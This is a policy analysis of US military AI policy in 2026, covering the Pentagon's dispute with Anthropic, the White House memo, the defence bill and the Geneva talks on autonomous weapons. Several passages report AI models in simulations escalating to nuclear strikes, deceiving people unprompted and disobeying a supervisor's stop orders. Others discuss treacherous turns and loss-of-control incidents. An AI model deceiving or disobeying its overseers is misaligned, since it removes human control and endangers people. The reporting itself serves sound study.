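The appeals court decided that the Pentagon could exclude a supplier, and the California court considered why the Pentagon had acted. Neither case settles whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, and doubt about that was one of Amodei's reasons for refusing. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted lawful use because it wanted to decide for itself whether to put Claude in a weapon, but the demand does not show that it planned to do so.

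The Pentagon's worry about suppliers is reasonable, because a commander who relies on software needs to know that its maker won't switch it off or change it during a battle. That worry could justify buying from another company, or a contract that rules out sudden changes. It is less clear that the worry justified a supply-chain designation, since Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

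### The price of refusing

The designation meant that Anthropic stood to lose far more than one contract by refusing the Pentagon's demands. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether they should stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Some of Anthropic's civilian customers also sell to the Pentagon, so a dispute about weapons could lose it unrelated business. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

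Hegseth's order on contract terms applies to all AI suppliers, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same "any lawful use" clause as Anthropic in contracts the order covers. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the Pentagon turned to other vendors after designating Anthropic a risk (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations).

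A company that signs the clause can still train its model to refuse some requests, or negotiate over where and how the military runs it, so the clause alone doesn't show everything a company agreed to. But once a supplier accepts every lawful use, the remaining limits on autonomous weapons come from the law and Pentagon policy. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, and the president told it to do so in June.

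One developer's refusal has little effect on what the military can do if another developer will agree. Suppose three companies make suitable models, and each has a 50% chance of insisting on a limit. If they decide independently, there is a 12.5% chance that all three insist, which leaves the Pentagon an 87.5% chance of finding a willing supplier. If fear of punishment reduces each company's chance of insisting to 20%, the Pentagon's chance rises to more than 99%. As in a stag hunt with several players, each company has to rely on all the others for its own restraint to achieve much.

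A developer's refusal can still be useful. It may deny the military the model best suited to a job, and the dispute drew senators' attention to rules that few people outside the Pentagon had read.

### New demands for assurance

The president's June memo is the strongest evidence against the view that competition has simply pushed safety aside. The White House requires the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt has four properties:

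- **Reliability** means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness** means keeping up that performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones.
- **Steerability** means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability** means that people can monitor a system and correct it when needed.

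Steerability comes close to what researchers mean by alignment, so the president was asking for a quality that Hegseth had been willing to accept in imperfect form five months earlier. The memo also requires agencies to prioritize research on all four properties and sets an early October deadline for drafting standard testing methods. It calls for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

The same memo tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to give staff the most advanced models "without delay". Nguyen sees no contradiction, because he thinks the administration is treating speed and safeguards as requirements that go together. He calls the resulting standard precise, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Under President Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models on a voluntary basis. The June memo brings testing inside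 the national security agencies, which know more about military uses but also want to use the models.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, is more critical, saying the memo only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Horowitz, in the second of the two essays, finds that the memo continues more of Biden's policy than it changes, especially in holding commanders responsible for how they use AI. He mainly doubts whether the administration will follow the memo, given its view of executive power.

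The memo's rules for suppliers could also work against safety. No company may disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. These rules protect a unit from losing its software during a mission. But if a developer discovered that a model sometimes ignored an order to stop, it would need official approval to fix or withdraw the model, and the military would be using a model with a known fault until approval came. An emergency procedure agreed beforehand would solve most of this problem.

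### The defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote detailed rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's enthusiasm for the weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. But the draft would require the weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to stop them and return them to manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

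The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive it, since the board can waive only non-statutory requirements. The test office would have to make sure the weapons work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. This would give the office more to do just as the Pentagon proposes to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

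A third provision would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help identify rare faults that ordinary trials usually miss. If a dozen units each report one strange event to the same place, someone may notice a pattern that no single unit could see. The database would work only if reporting a near miss did not damage an officer's career or a project's ranking.

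The committee would also forbid using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though it did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Parts came from Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, who wanted people to keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Members of both parties were evidently willing to regulate the weapons during what Hegseth calls a race.

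Some analysts think the committee got the balance wrong. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, see important gaps in the senators' protection of civilians. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust safeguards into the final bill. Horowitz and Kahn object to "micro-level regulation" in their Council on Foreign Relations article. Detailed rules can indeed become outdated. For example, a requirement for human supervision may not suit a drone that must operate without a radio link. But the requirement to record target choices and report failures would be useful for almost any weapon, even as the technology changes.

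The committee's rules will not be binding unless they become law. The December text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on deputy directors for the test office, regional test hubs and an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes. That pathway could remove duplicated trials or let programmes skip important ones, depending on how the Pentagon uses it.

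### Testing in China and Russia

Much less is known about how China and Russia test autonomous weapons. The White House asserts that America's competitors use military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it offers no evidence in the memo and has an interest in making those competitors look worse. China's purchase requests show that its military wants machines that can find and strike targets, but not how many trials such a machine must pass or who can stop a project that fails them.

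In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). A weapon can still be poorly tested even if humans are involved in its decisions.

Russia has apparently tested autonomous weapons in combat. Ukrainian officials described the autonomous Molniya flights around Zaporizhzhia, one of which killed three people, as tests. Russia may learn quickly from flying against real defences, but much of the harm from failures falls on civilians. One drone is weak evidence of Russian practice in general, and Ukraine reportedly tested its own autonomous drones in combat too.

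Without this information, Pentagon officials may assume that China skips long trials and feel foolish for insisting on them. If they are wrong, the United States could give up testing to keep up with a rival that still does it, much as it once built missiles to close a nonexistent gap with the Soviet Union.

### Foreign rivalry, domestic politics and commerce

Officials justify most of these changes by pointing to foreign adversaries. A better test is whether a change would have made sense without any.

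| Change | Reason officials give | Would it make sense without a foreign rival? |
|---|---|---|
| **New models within 30 days** | Troops need the latest models. | Partly, because AI companies set the pace by releasing new models so often. |
| **"Any lawful use" terms** | Suppliers should not restrict lawful operations. | Mostly, because the dispute is about who decides. |
| **Smaller test office** | The office duplicated other work. | Yes, as a way to save money and reduce oversight. |
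| **Autonomous Warfare Command** | The military needs cheap drones in large numbers. | Much less, because the need depends on whom it may have to fight. |
| **Faster approval of counter-drone weapons** | Approval takes too long. | Hardly, because the weapons exist to stop enemy drones. |

Rivalry probably explains most of the rush to buy drones and counter-drone weapons, and it also has some influence on autonomy. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that American defence leaders have said they may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, mentioned China when he complained about Anthropic's limits.

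Rivalry is a weaker explanation for the changes that most affect safety. Hegseth never names China or Russia in his strategy, and he doesn't claim that an advance by either country had made American testing too slow. He wrote that the United States already leads in military AI and should build on that lead. In the Armstrong model, a country with a secure lead can be more careful. Hegseth may have thought the lead was fragile, but he didn't argue that in the strategy.

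In the strategy, Hegseth wrote that the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector was fuelling the race. The 30-day target ties the Pentagon's timetable to the release dates of companies that compete mainly with one another for customers. If OpenAI releases a model early because Google is about to release one, military testers have to start earlier too, whatever China is doing.

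The influence of domestic politics is clearest in the contract terms. Hegseth put the "any lawful use" order under a heading about "utopian idealism", next to a ban on models with ideological "tuning" and an attack on diversity programmes. Those are subjects of domestic American debate. Foreign rivalry still made the order easier to defend, because limits on a supplier's product sound more dangerous when war seems possible.

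Comparing administrations also points to domestic politics as a cause. The Biden administration faced the same main rivals when it revised Directive 3000.09 in 2023, but it kept the senior reviews. Later that year it announced Replicator to counter China, so it was also concerned about falling behind. The comparison is imperfect, because AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026 and Russia began using autonomous drones. But nothing China or Russia is known to have done required the Pentagon to halve its test office or designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

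Domestic politics and commerce therefore seem to have done more than foreign rivalry to weaken testing and developers' limits, with rivalry providing much of the justification. Internal documents could overturn this judgement if they showed, for example, that officials cut a trial short after learning that China was about to field a similar weapon. If a future administration restores the test office while competition with China is just as intense, the cuts were a political choice, but if it leaves the office small and cites Chinese progress, rivalry deserves more of the blame.

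## Whether a weapons race makes later AI less safe

A race in autonomous weapons could lower safety standards for the weapons without making more capable AI less safe. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn come close to this position in their October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, which treats autonomous weapons and frontier AI safety as different problems. They argue that weapons need narrow, well-bounded software and that the autonomy in many existing weapons comes from older AI methods or vision models.

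An army that wants more autonomous drones is not competing with frontier AI developers for the same chips. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who worry about these weapons, looked at the computer aboard the V-BAT, a drone from the American company Shield AI that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its small Nvidia module performs 100 trillion operations a second. American limits on chip exports at the time began at 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much.

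The two problems are also different kinds of risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies autonomous weapons as misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, and puts misalignment, where a system pursues something its developers did not want, in a separate category. A drone that kills its owner's intended targets is working as intended. But the survey also lists racing among the pressures that worsen every category of risk, so the two problems could still share a cause.

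Apart from the weapons' software, a weapons race could affect later AI safety by changing who builds frontier AI, how openly they work, what governments can agree on, and how cautiously armies use the resulting systems. One way to test each effect is to imagine that the United States, China and Russia gave up fully autonomous weapons but kept competing in everything else. If the pressure on frontier AI would stay the same, the weapons are not its cause. The influence may also run the other way. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to build AGI would speed up the automation of warfare, so evidence that both races are under way would not show which one drives the other.

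### Shared developers and models

Frontier models can do military work without being installed in a weapon. They can sift intelligence and plan strikes, and might one day direct drone swarms. If armed forces want AI agents for these jobs, developers have a reason to build models that refuse fewer requests and act with less supervision, and to deliver them on a military timetable. The same companies serve civilians, so changes they make for the military could end up in civilian products.

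AI companies have moved closer to the military. In early 2024, OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to develop military applications of frontier models. Contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes how to carry out an attack.

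The distinction between headquarters software and weapons is also becoming less clear. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists military AI systems that companies and armies have announced, including Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese military's ChatBIT, both at the demonstration stage. Shield AI's Hivemind, which was already in use, helps with command and also coordinates drone swarms. Horowitz and Kahn separate decision support from weapons because a person stands between the two, but that separation is harder to maintain when one program does both jobs.

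Experiments suggest why the choice of model would matter. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study that put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at the start by a statistically significant amount, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some deceived people without being told to and disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not eliminate these behaviors.

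These were simulations with models that developers have since replaced several times. They also tested ordinary commercial models, so they can't show that military work made a model worse, which is the step in the argument with the least evidence. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" changes what a supplier permits, but not necessarily how it trains its models. A company with a huge civilian market has strong reasons to train them for that market.

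Most of the military demand would also survive if countries gave up fully autonomous weapons, because an officer can use an AI planner with piloted aircraft. The exception is demand from swarms too large for people to direct, which need an AI system at headquarters. In 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues urged AI researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in weapons, since these would suit machines that fight without people nearby. They added that specialised models would be easier to develop fully and to fit into existing command systems. They largely agree with Horowitz and Kahn on the engineering but are less confident that armies will stick to narrow software.

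### Secrecy and limits on research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry that once these weapons become central to national defence, governments will regard machine learning as a defence technology and have a reason to control who studies it, what they publish and where they travel. The 2024 paper cites American visa bans on some Chinese researchers and Chinese universities that the United States blacklisted for helping to develop AI weapons. The 2025 paper adds that classified funding could stop university laboratories from publishing or working with foreigners. It also warns that rushing general-purpose models into military use encourages premature deployment, especially in classified settings.

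A weapons race could make later AI less safe because researchers can only find faults in models they can study. If a model deceived its operators on a classified network, developers elsewhere would not hear about it and might repeat the mistake. American and Chinese researchers would also find it harder to share methods for preventing such failures, even when sharing them would benefit both countries.

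The US government tightened its control over frontier models in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. But officials were reacting to what the models could do, so they would probably have acted the same way if nobody had been building autonomous weapons.

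The chip controls suggest the same thing. The limits on sales to China did not cover chips like the one in the V-BAT, so a wish to keep autonomous drones from China does not explain them well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think such controls cannot stop these weapons from spreading anyway, and that controls on people can backfire. During the early Cold War, the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who then became the father of China's rocket programme. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would rather governments protected trained weapons models and military data, because good data is likely to be scarcer than algorithms or chips. A government that took this advice could compete in autonomous weapons while leaving most AI research open.

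It is also unclear whether secrecy makes AI less safe on balance. In the Armstrong race model, rivals who know less about each other sometimes take fewer risks, but openness helps in models where rivals can respond over time. Some restrictions also protect people directly, such as keeping a model with dangerous capabilities from the public.

### Distrust and the proposals to slow down

A developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's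 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among the American companies. The signatories wanted the tools ready for later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also worried that refusing to build the technology could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November, he stressed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risks depends on how developers build AI, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. In December, he said he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China,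 and warned against an American delay without one, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

On Amodei's terms, a pause in frontier AI depends on what China will agree to and what others can verify. A weapons race could make agreement harder by adding to the fear on both sides. It could also increase the military value of frontier models. If AI agents came to plan drone campaigns, a deal to slow their development would also limit each country's armed forces. Generals would oppose such a deal, though they might ignore one that covered only chatbots.

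Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei calling his position on China "hawkish" and accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, American leaders who declare a race may provoke China into one.

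This dispute is about who leads in AI as a whole, and it is hard to say how much autonomous weapons add to it. The United States and China also quarrel over Taiwan, trade and chips. Those quarrels would continue even if both countries gave up autonomous weapons, and Amodei would still have his reasons to insist on including China.

Hostile governments can also reach agreements. Fujimoto and Benz recount how the United States and the Soviet Union kept seeking nuclear advantages until the competition destabilised deterrence on both sides, which led them to negotiate limits on missile defences and several kinds of missile. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. An alarming race in autonomous weapons could push governments towards talks in the same way, though it would be reckless to count on it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature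 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries that limits the size of AI training runs and curbs dangerous research. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other.

### Practice for governing general AI

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre argues that talks on autonomous weapons would be a "dry run" for governing AGI, an opportunity that a weapons race would waste. He doubts that the institutions needed to govern AGI will appear quickly or from nowhere. The talks would provide practice with the disputes over national power that would dominate a race to AGI. Bodies that already discuss AI, such as the OECD and international standards organisations, don't get this practice because they tend to leave out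 military questions so that their members can agree more easily.

Aguirre also sees a technical parallel between autonomous weapons and frontier AI models. Designers must decide whether a weapon should be able to refuse an illegal order. Allowing refusal creates an armed machine that may disobey people, but preventing it removes a safeguard, because human soldiers sometimes do refuse. Frontier developers face a similar choice about how far a model should obey its users, so rules for weapons might inform rules for models, and vice versa.

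Bogosian replied that governments should prepare to develop AGI responsibly, not to ban it, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would give up a chance to practise building safe systems. Bogosian was also unsure whether lessons from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, would help much with AGI, and thought that governments could more easily agree on civilian AI or supercomputing. Bogosian conceded that agreement on AI weapons looked relatively easy in 2020, but expected it to become harder as the weapons became more useful in battle.

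Aguirre answered that the Biological Weapons Convention is a better comparison, and that it has taught governments something about controlling dangerous technology. He said engineers could still practise on non-lethal systems and many defences, which a ban would not cover. He saw no reason to be confident that the other subjects would be easier to agree on, and thought that if they were, agreement might be worth little, because the aim is to show that rivals can agree about something that matters to their armed forces.

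Events have supported Bogosian's prediction. Drones now carry out most strikes in Ukraine, and the Geneva talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. This does not refute Aguirre, because failed talks can also set a precedent. Governments that could not agree to limit drones may conclude that trying to limit AGI is hopeless.

That conclusion would be premature because autonomous weapons and frontier AI may need different controls, which also weakens Aguirre's argument. Drones are cheap and use chips found in ordinary commercial products, while frontier AI needs large data centres and comes from a small number of companies. A method for limiting one may be useless for the other, so success or failure with the weapons would be weak evidence about whether AGI can be limited. Experience with the weapons might still help with AGI, because there would be diplomats who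 understand the technology, officials who know their counterparts, and some idea of which promises rivals will make.

### Deployment under the pressure of war

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other wars not fought between great powers could increase the expected harm from loss of control. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses. A weapons race matters to their argument mainly because, they suggest, the existence of autonomous weapons may strengthen leaders' belief that whoever deploys military AI first will gain a lasting advantage.

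Leaders who believed this might put poorly aligned AI into military command, logistics or intelligence rather than take the time to make it safer. They might also let it read secret communications, issue orders or act without approval. Kempkey and colleagues think this is most likely in fragile states, where a long war leaves too few capable officials and AI could fill the empty posts.

People might miss signs of a failure in a war zone, or be unable to respond. Outsiders may not know what is happening there, and if they learn of a failure, they may be unable to tell whether an AI system caused it. There may be nobody with the authority or safe access to inspect the system and shut it down. Systems from different armies could also interact in harmful ways that testing each system alone would not reveal.

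Kempkey and colleagues give no probabilities for this hypothesis because they think numbers would create false precision, but an example with invented numbers can show how the risks combine. Suppose that in peacetime there is a 10% chance that a government deploys a misaligned system, a 20% chance that it then gives the system enough power to do serious damage, and a 30% chance that people then fail to stop it. The chance of all three is 0.6%. If war makes each step 1.5 times as likely, the total rises to about 2%, more than three times the peacetime figure. But if war makes commanders wary of unpredictable systems and halves the chance of deployment to 5%, while still making the other two steps 1.5 times as likely, the total is about 0.7%, close to the peacetime figure.

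Kempkey and colleagues take that wariness seriously, since a failure in battle could be disastrous for commanders. They also have other doubts, because AI could strengthen a weak government by improving its records and coordination, and satellite images could make a war zone easier to watch. The whole argument also assumes that armies in smaller wars will get highly capable AI, and Kempkey and colleagues do not predict when.

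The war in Ukraine shows that fighting speeds up deployment, since both armies have reportedly tried autonomous drones in combat. But those drones run narrow software that cannot form its own plans. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of how conflict affects loss of control. They cite two incidents from July 2026, one documented by the UK AI Security Institute and one during a model evaluation involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither happened on a battlefield, which suggests that developers can run into such problems without pressure from war.

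### What armies could contribute to safety

Military demand could also make later AI safer. Bogosian points to strict military testing and to scrutiny by ethics panels and international watchdogs. If an army refuses to buy a system until its maker can show how it fails, the maker has a reason to find out. The White House's June memo calls for research on controlling and steering AI, which civilian developers also need.

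Some methods for testing autonomous weapons should carry over easily to medical or financial AI. In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from images of forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Repeated tuning for one test site can also make a model worse in places its training covered. The researchers want countries to develop common standards for measuring how far performance drops in unfamiliar settings, and to record faults that appear only after deployment. A voluntary group of countries could maintain the standards and each government could run its own tests, so none would have to reveal a weapon's secrets.

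Military testing would help less with the problems that most worry frontier researchers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems aligned during training but shows different priorities once it is capable enough in the real world. Tests of a drone's vision model, which has no long-term aims to hide, reveal little about this. Armies would learn about it only by testing frontier models for military work, which would end the separation that Horowitz and Kahn rely on. Classification could also keep the results from the civilian developers who need them most.

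### How well the evidence supports each route

Horowitz and Kahn are right about the software on today's drones, and the evidence does not suggest that a better targeting model makes a frontier model more dangerous. A weapons race could still make later AI less safe through its effects on companies, governments and armies. Those effects depend more on military competition in AI generally than on whether drones choose their own targets, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons alone would probably remove only a small part of the pressure on frontier AI.

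The route through shared developers and models has the best support because the partnerships and products already exist, but there is no good evidence yet that military work has made civilian models less safe. Distrust has the next best support. It clearly limits what Amodei and others will accept, but how much of it comes from the weapons is unknown. Governments have also restricted AI research and models, mostly for other reasons. Aguirre's case for practice rests on analogy, and no example of the wartime route has been documented yet. This order reflects the strength of the evidence, although the wartime route could do the most damage if Kempkey and colleagues are right.

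| Route, from most to least supported | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared developers and models** | A developer weakens a safeguard in its civilian models after a military customer asks for the change. | Developers keep military versions separate, and their civilian models do equally well on safety tests after large defence contracts. |
| **Distrust** | American or Chinese negotiators reject limits on frontier AI and cite the other side's autonomous weapons in private records as well as in public. | The two countries agree to slow frontier AI while both continue to expand their autonomous forces. |
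| **Secrecy** | A government classifies or blocks AI safety research because of its value for autonomous weapons. | New restrictions follow advances in hacking or biology and do not vary with the importance of drones. |
| **Practice for AGI** | Officials drafting an agreement on frontier AI reuse rules, staff or procedures from the weapons talks. | Governments limit frontier AI without using anything from the weapons talks, or agree on weapons and find that none of it applies. |
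| **Pressure of war** | An army at war gives a general-purpose AI agent powers that it withheld in peacetime, despite known warning signs. | Armies at war keep choosing narrow, predictable systems even when they have access to capable agents. |

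## Whether the powers could agree on limits and check them

Most governments want negotiations on autonomous weapons, but several of the leading developers have resisted them. Even a willing government would hesitate to sign a treaty if it couldn't check that others were complying, and compliance is hard to check because an autonomous drone can look exactly like a piloted one.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

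The CCW regulates each kind of weapon through a separate protocol, which binds only the states that join it. States last agreed on a new protocol in 2003 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Supporters of a treaty hoped that the review conference opening in Geneva on 16 November 2026 would start negotiations on a protocol for autonomous weapons. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to work towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

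The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted the protocol to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that behave unpredictably. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support, but the expert group had left it out of its September text, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference documents.

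The United States argued for a non-binding text. In a paper dated 4 November, it said governments could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians if used properly.

Jurist reports that Russia held that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to talk informally. Creutz quotes an earlier Russian statement opposing "any artificial prohibitions" on developing or using the weapons.

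Creutz groups Israel with Russia and the United States as states that see no need for new binding rules. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

China has said that it could support a binding treaty "when conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on which weapons it would cover. Its 2022 proposal would ban very little. It describes unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to change themselves by learning. Hardly any general would want a weapon with all of these traits, and the ban would not cover a drone that could be switched off.

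The talks ran through their final night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a draft from about 2 a.m. under which states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the mention of prohibitions, and an hour later they announced a deal.

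| | What states would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico** | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| **Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair** | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **United States** | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| **Adopted decision** | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

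Under the adopted decision, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group will also recommend whether to make the instrument a binding protocol. Since the group works by consensus, any member can block that recommendation.

Russia and the United States both got most of what they wanted, but the final document does not record who objected to what, so accounts of who weakened the deal rely on diplomats and reporters. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasises Russia's role, while Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States.

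The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the result a "significant step forward". That is defensible, because the expert group previously had only to list the elements of an instrument and now has to write one. The conference also endorsed the September text, under which states should limit an autonomous weapon's targets, duration and area, and be able to stop it where feasible. But the text gives no figures for these limits, and two years is a long time in this field. Russia's autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia came about two years after Ukraine's reported test at Chasiv Yar.

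### Votes and declarations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states can't block its resolutions. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes again in December.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full Assembly, December 2024** | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| **First Committee, November 2025** | 156 | 5 | 8 |
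| **Full Assembly, December 2025** | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| **First Committee, October 2026** | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The most important change was in the American position. In December 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* does not list the United States among the countries that abstained. In October 2026 the United States and Israel also voted against. China abstained both times.

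The resolutions had become more demanding, which could explain part of this change. The 2024 one created a forum for discussion. The 2025 text asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations" and mentioned the risk of an arms race, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2026 the committee called for negotiations. But in December 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI that, according to a UN summary, set up informal exchanges of views, so it evidently objected to more than binding rules.

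These majorities overstate support for a treaty. The 2026 resolution called for an "instrument", which need not be binding. Midway through the Geneva conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is a majority of the CCW's members but far fewer than 163.

Voluntary declarations have lost support among the major powers. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a blueprint at a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. At the next summit in the series, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, Hiebert reports, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. The American refusal makes it harder to accept the country's argument for non-binding rules as sincere, although Washington may have objected to the contents of that declaration.

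The United States and China reached a narrow agreement in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no means of checking compliance, but each government could believe the other because neither had much reason to hand that decision to a machine. According to Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi extended the idea to military AI decisions in general in November 2026. That broader commitment would be much harder to rely on, because both countries' armed forces have strong reasons to automate those decisions.

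### A setting that outsiders cannot see

Arms control has worked best for large objects that change slowly. American and Soviet satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors later counted the warheads on individual missiles. But a drone's autonomy may depend only on a software setting, since a drone that homes in on a target chosen by a person already has the hardware to choose targets itself.

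An army with 50,000 such drones and 200 technicians could convert the whole fleet in about 21 hours if each technician needed five minutes to load new software onto a drone. If the drones accept updates by radio, the conversion could take minutes. Inspectors who found only piloted drones could therefore not be sure that the drones were still piloted two days later.

Cooperation in the adoption game depends on each side seeing what the other has done, so a state that fears its rival will switch to full autonomy undetected has a reason to prepare to do the same.

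A ban on testing drones in autonomous mode could give rivals more warning before an army used them that way. An army that has never run such tests can't be sure its drones will work, and the thousands of flights needed to find rare faults might attract attention. But piloted and autonomous drones look alike on a test range, and outsiders can't see tests run in a simulator. Both armies in Ukraine have also reportedly tested autonomous drones in battle.

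### What each kind of check would miss

Limits on targets, areas and duration can reduce harm even when nobody verifies them. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip 200 metres wide covers 20 square kilometres in an hour. If there are three civilian vehicles per square kilometre, it would pass 60 that it might mistake for targets in that hour, but only ten if its flight were limited to ten minutes.

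Serious breaches would sometimes leave evidence, such as wreckage in a town where a state had promised not to use autonomous weapons. But a piloted drone can leave the same wreckage, and the state can say that a person ordered the attack. A ban on targeting people would be similarly hard to check, because investigators may be unable to tell whether the software was looking for a car or for its driver.

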